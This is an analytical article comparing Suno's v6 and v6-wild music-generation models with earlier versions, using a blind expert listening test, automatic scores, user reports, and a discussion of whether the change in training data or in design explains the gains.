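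Comparing each model's lead over the same rivals doesn't show whether v6 is better than v5.5 either. v5.5 led Lyria 3.5 by 86 points on the instrumental list, and v6 leads it by 93 on the vocal list, which suggests little progress. But v5.5 trailed Mureka V9 by 6 points on the instrumental list, and v6 leads it by 81 on the vocal list, which suggests a lot. Mureka V9 may be better at instrumental music than at singing.

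### v6 and v6-wild against older Suno models

The YuE2 listening test is the best available evidence on whether Suno's models have improved. The researchers hired 62 people with conservatory training or a background in audio AI research. They compared pairs of songs in random order without knowing which models had made them, and had to listen to at least 30 seconds of each song. Every batch of 32 questions included five hidden checks, such as two identical recordings that should be called a tie. If someone failed more than one check, the researchers discarded that person's answers for the whole batch. The 192 prompts came from real user requests, about half in Chinese and half in English.

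The researchers compared each Suno model with YuE2 and never compared two Suno models directly. For each prompt, software chose the best of eight YuE2 songs. For the Suno models, the researchers generated two songs per prompt and kept the one with fewer errors in the sung words. Each Suno model's overall result comes from 209 to 218 judgments.

The table shows the share of votes for each Suno model against YuE2, with ties counted as half a vote.

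| Criterion | v4.5 | v5 | v5.5 | v6 | v6-wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 37% | 50% | 56% | 64% | 53% |
| Musicality | 42% | 51% | 55% | 65% | 55% |
| Fit with the prompt and lyrics | 39% | 52% | 56% | 60% | 53% |
| Audio quality | 32% | 44% | 46% | 51% | 39% |
| Vocals | 39% | 51% | 56% | 58% | 50% |
| Accompaniment | 39% | 54% | 54% | 61% | 51% |

v6 did better than every older Suno model on every criterion. Its lead over v4.5 is far too large to be luck, but its lead over v5.5 is less certain. The Bradley–Terry method gives an estimate of how v6 and v5.5 would do against each other. v6 won 1.77 votes for each vote that YuE2 won, and v5.5 won 1.26. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1.4 votes for v6 per vote for v5.5, or about 58%. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 48% to 68%.

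The researchers also compared both models with YuE2's standard setting, which chooses from two songs instead of eight. Against it, v6 won 60% of the votes and v5.5 won 53%, which implies that v6 would win about 57% against v5.5. So v6 is probably a modest improvement on v5.5. The two results aren't fully independent, since they come from the same group of experts.

v6-wild scored slightly below v5.5 overall in both sets of comparisons. In the first set it was also clearly weaker on audio quality, with 39% of the votes against 46% for v5.5. Shulman's "higher quality" was about the whole family, and this test doesn't support it for v6-wild. A model meant for exploration might still be worth using if its best songs are exceptional, but the researchers chose between only two v6-wild songs per prompt, and only by how accurately they sang the words.

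The scores for each criterion also provide a rough check of Suno's more specific claims. The v6 model scored ten points higher than v5.5 on musicality, which includes expressive coherence, so there is some support for the "more expressive" claim. It gained less on audio quality (five points) and fit with the prompt (four points). Brody may be right that v6 follows detailed instructions better, but the prompts in this test weren't chosen for their detail.

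The researchers' automatic measures gave a different order. On SongBench, v6 averaged 6.56, below all three older Suno models, including v5.5 (6.72) and v5 (6.87). v6 also got 7.6% of the speech sounds in the sung lyrics wrong, compared with 6.0% for v5.5. The researchers transcribed each v6 song four times and kept the best result, but don't report doing so for v5.5, so the comparison may even favour v6.

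If Suno measured lyric accuracy the same way, its claim to be better "on every metric" would be wrong, but nobody outside the company knows what it measured. Where the experts' ratings and the software's scores differ on overall quality, the experts' ratings deserve more weight, and the researchers treat the listening test as their main evidence. The researchers also had no obvious reason to favor v6, which beat their own model.

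The listening results include votes up to September 21, 12 days after the launch, so they wouldn't reflect any later changes to the models. The researchers didn't test v6-mini or measure speed. No published test appears to compare v6-mini with v4.5-all, the model it replaced for free users.

### User reports and old prompts

Individual users disagree. Digimuziek was pleased with how well v6 follows instructions, including requests for edits. Roo Knows describes the launch-day notes of a Japanese reviewer who could not clearly tell v6 from v5.5 but found v6-mini surprisingly good for a free model. These anecdotes are consistent with listeners preferring v6 about 58% of the time, because one person trying a few songs could easily come away with either impression.

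Many subscribers will have judged v6 by running a favourite v5.5 prompt through it, which puts v6 at a disadvantage. A subscriber who refined a prompt on v5.5 kept the words that worked, some perhaps only because of that model's quirks. v6 was trained from scratch and may respond to the same words differently. According to Roo Knows, the launch-day tester also found that the Variety slider's rewritten prompts were short and weaker than the originals, and recommended turning the setting off.

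Memory adds to the problem because people tend to remember their best songs. Suppose v5.5 and v6 are equally good, and a subscriber compares the best of 20 old songs with the better of two new ones. On average, the best of 20 is about 1.9 standard deviations above the model's average and the better of two is about 0.6 above it, so v6 would seem much worse.

A fairer test would use old songs picked at random, along with their original prompts. Subscribers can still run one because their old songs remain in their libraries. They would put as much effort into adapting each prompt to v6 as they once did for v5.5, and note whether Max Mode was on, since it gives v6 extra help. Someone else would then play the songs without saying which model made each one.

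### Did the improvement come from the data?

Music Business Worldwide asked Brody how v6 could be better than its predecessors without recordings from Universal and Sony. He credited much of the improvement to research, model design and tuning on users' preferences rather than to the training data.

Other models show that this is possible. The YuE2 researchers compared two designs of similar size, trained on the same amount of data. One used a single model to plan the music and produce the sound, and the other split the work between two models. Experts gave the single model 59% of the votes, counting ties as half. In another experiment, the researchers tested one trained model with and without first writing out the melody and chords. The version that wrote them out first won 57% of the votes.

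Both effects are about as large as the estimated improvement from v5.5 to v6, and neither needed more recordings. The MusicRL experiments showed that preference tuning can help too. Brody's explanation is therefore plausible, but these experiments were on other models and don't show what design and tuning did in v6.

Suno changed the training data and the design at the same time. It trained the older models on tens of millions of songs, according to MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music*, and v6 on a different collection. Comparing v5.5 with v6 therefore can't separate the effects of the two changes. Separating them would require two more models, each with only one of the changes.

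| | Old training data | New training data |
|---|---|---|
| Old design and tuning | v5.5 | Model A, not known to exist |
| New design and tuning | Model B, not known to exist | v6 |

Comparing v6 with Model A in a blind test would show how much the new design and tuning contributed, because both would have learned from the same recordings. Comparing v6 with Model B would show the effect of the change in data. If listeners preferred Model B, v6 would be good despite its data, and Brody would be right that the design made up for the loss. To isolate the effect of the Universal and Sony recordings, Suno would have to train two otherwise identical models on the same total amount of music, one with those recordings and one without. If the amounts differed, the result could reflect the size of the collection.

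Only Suno could run these tests on its own models, and it would be legally risky for Suno to train a new model on Universal and Sony recordings while those companies are suing it. The version trained without the recordings would also have to exclude songs made by Suno's older models, because those songs could pass on some of the recordings' influence.
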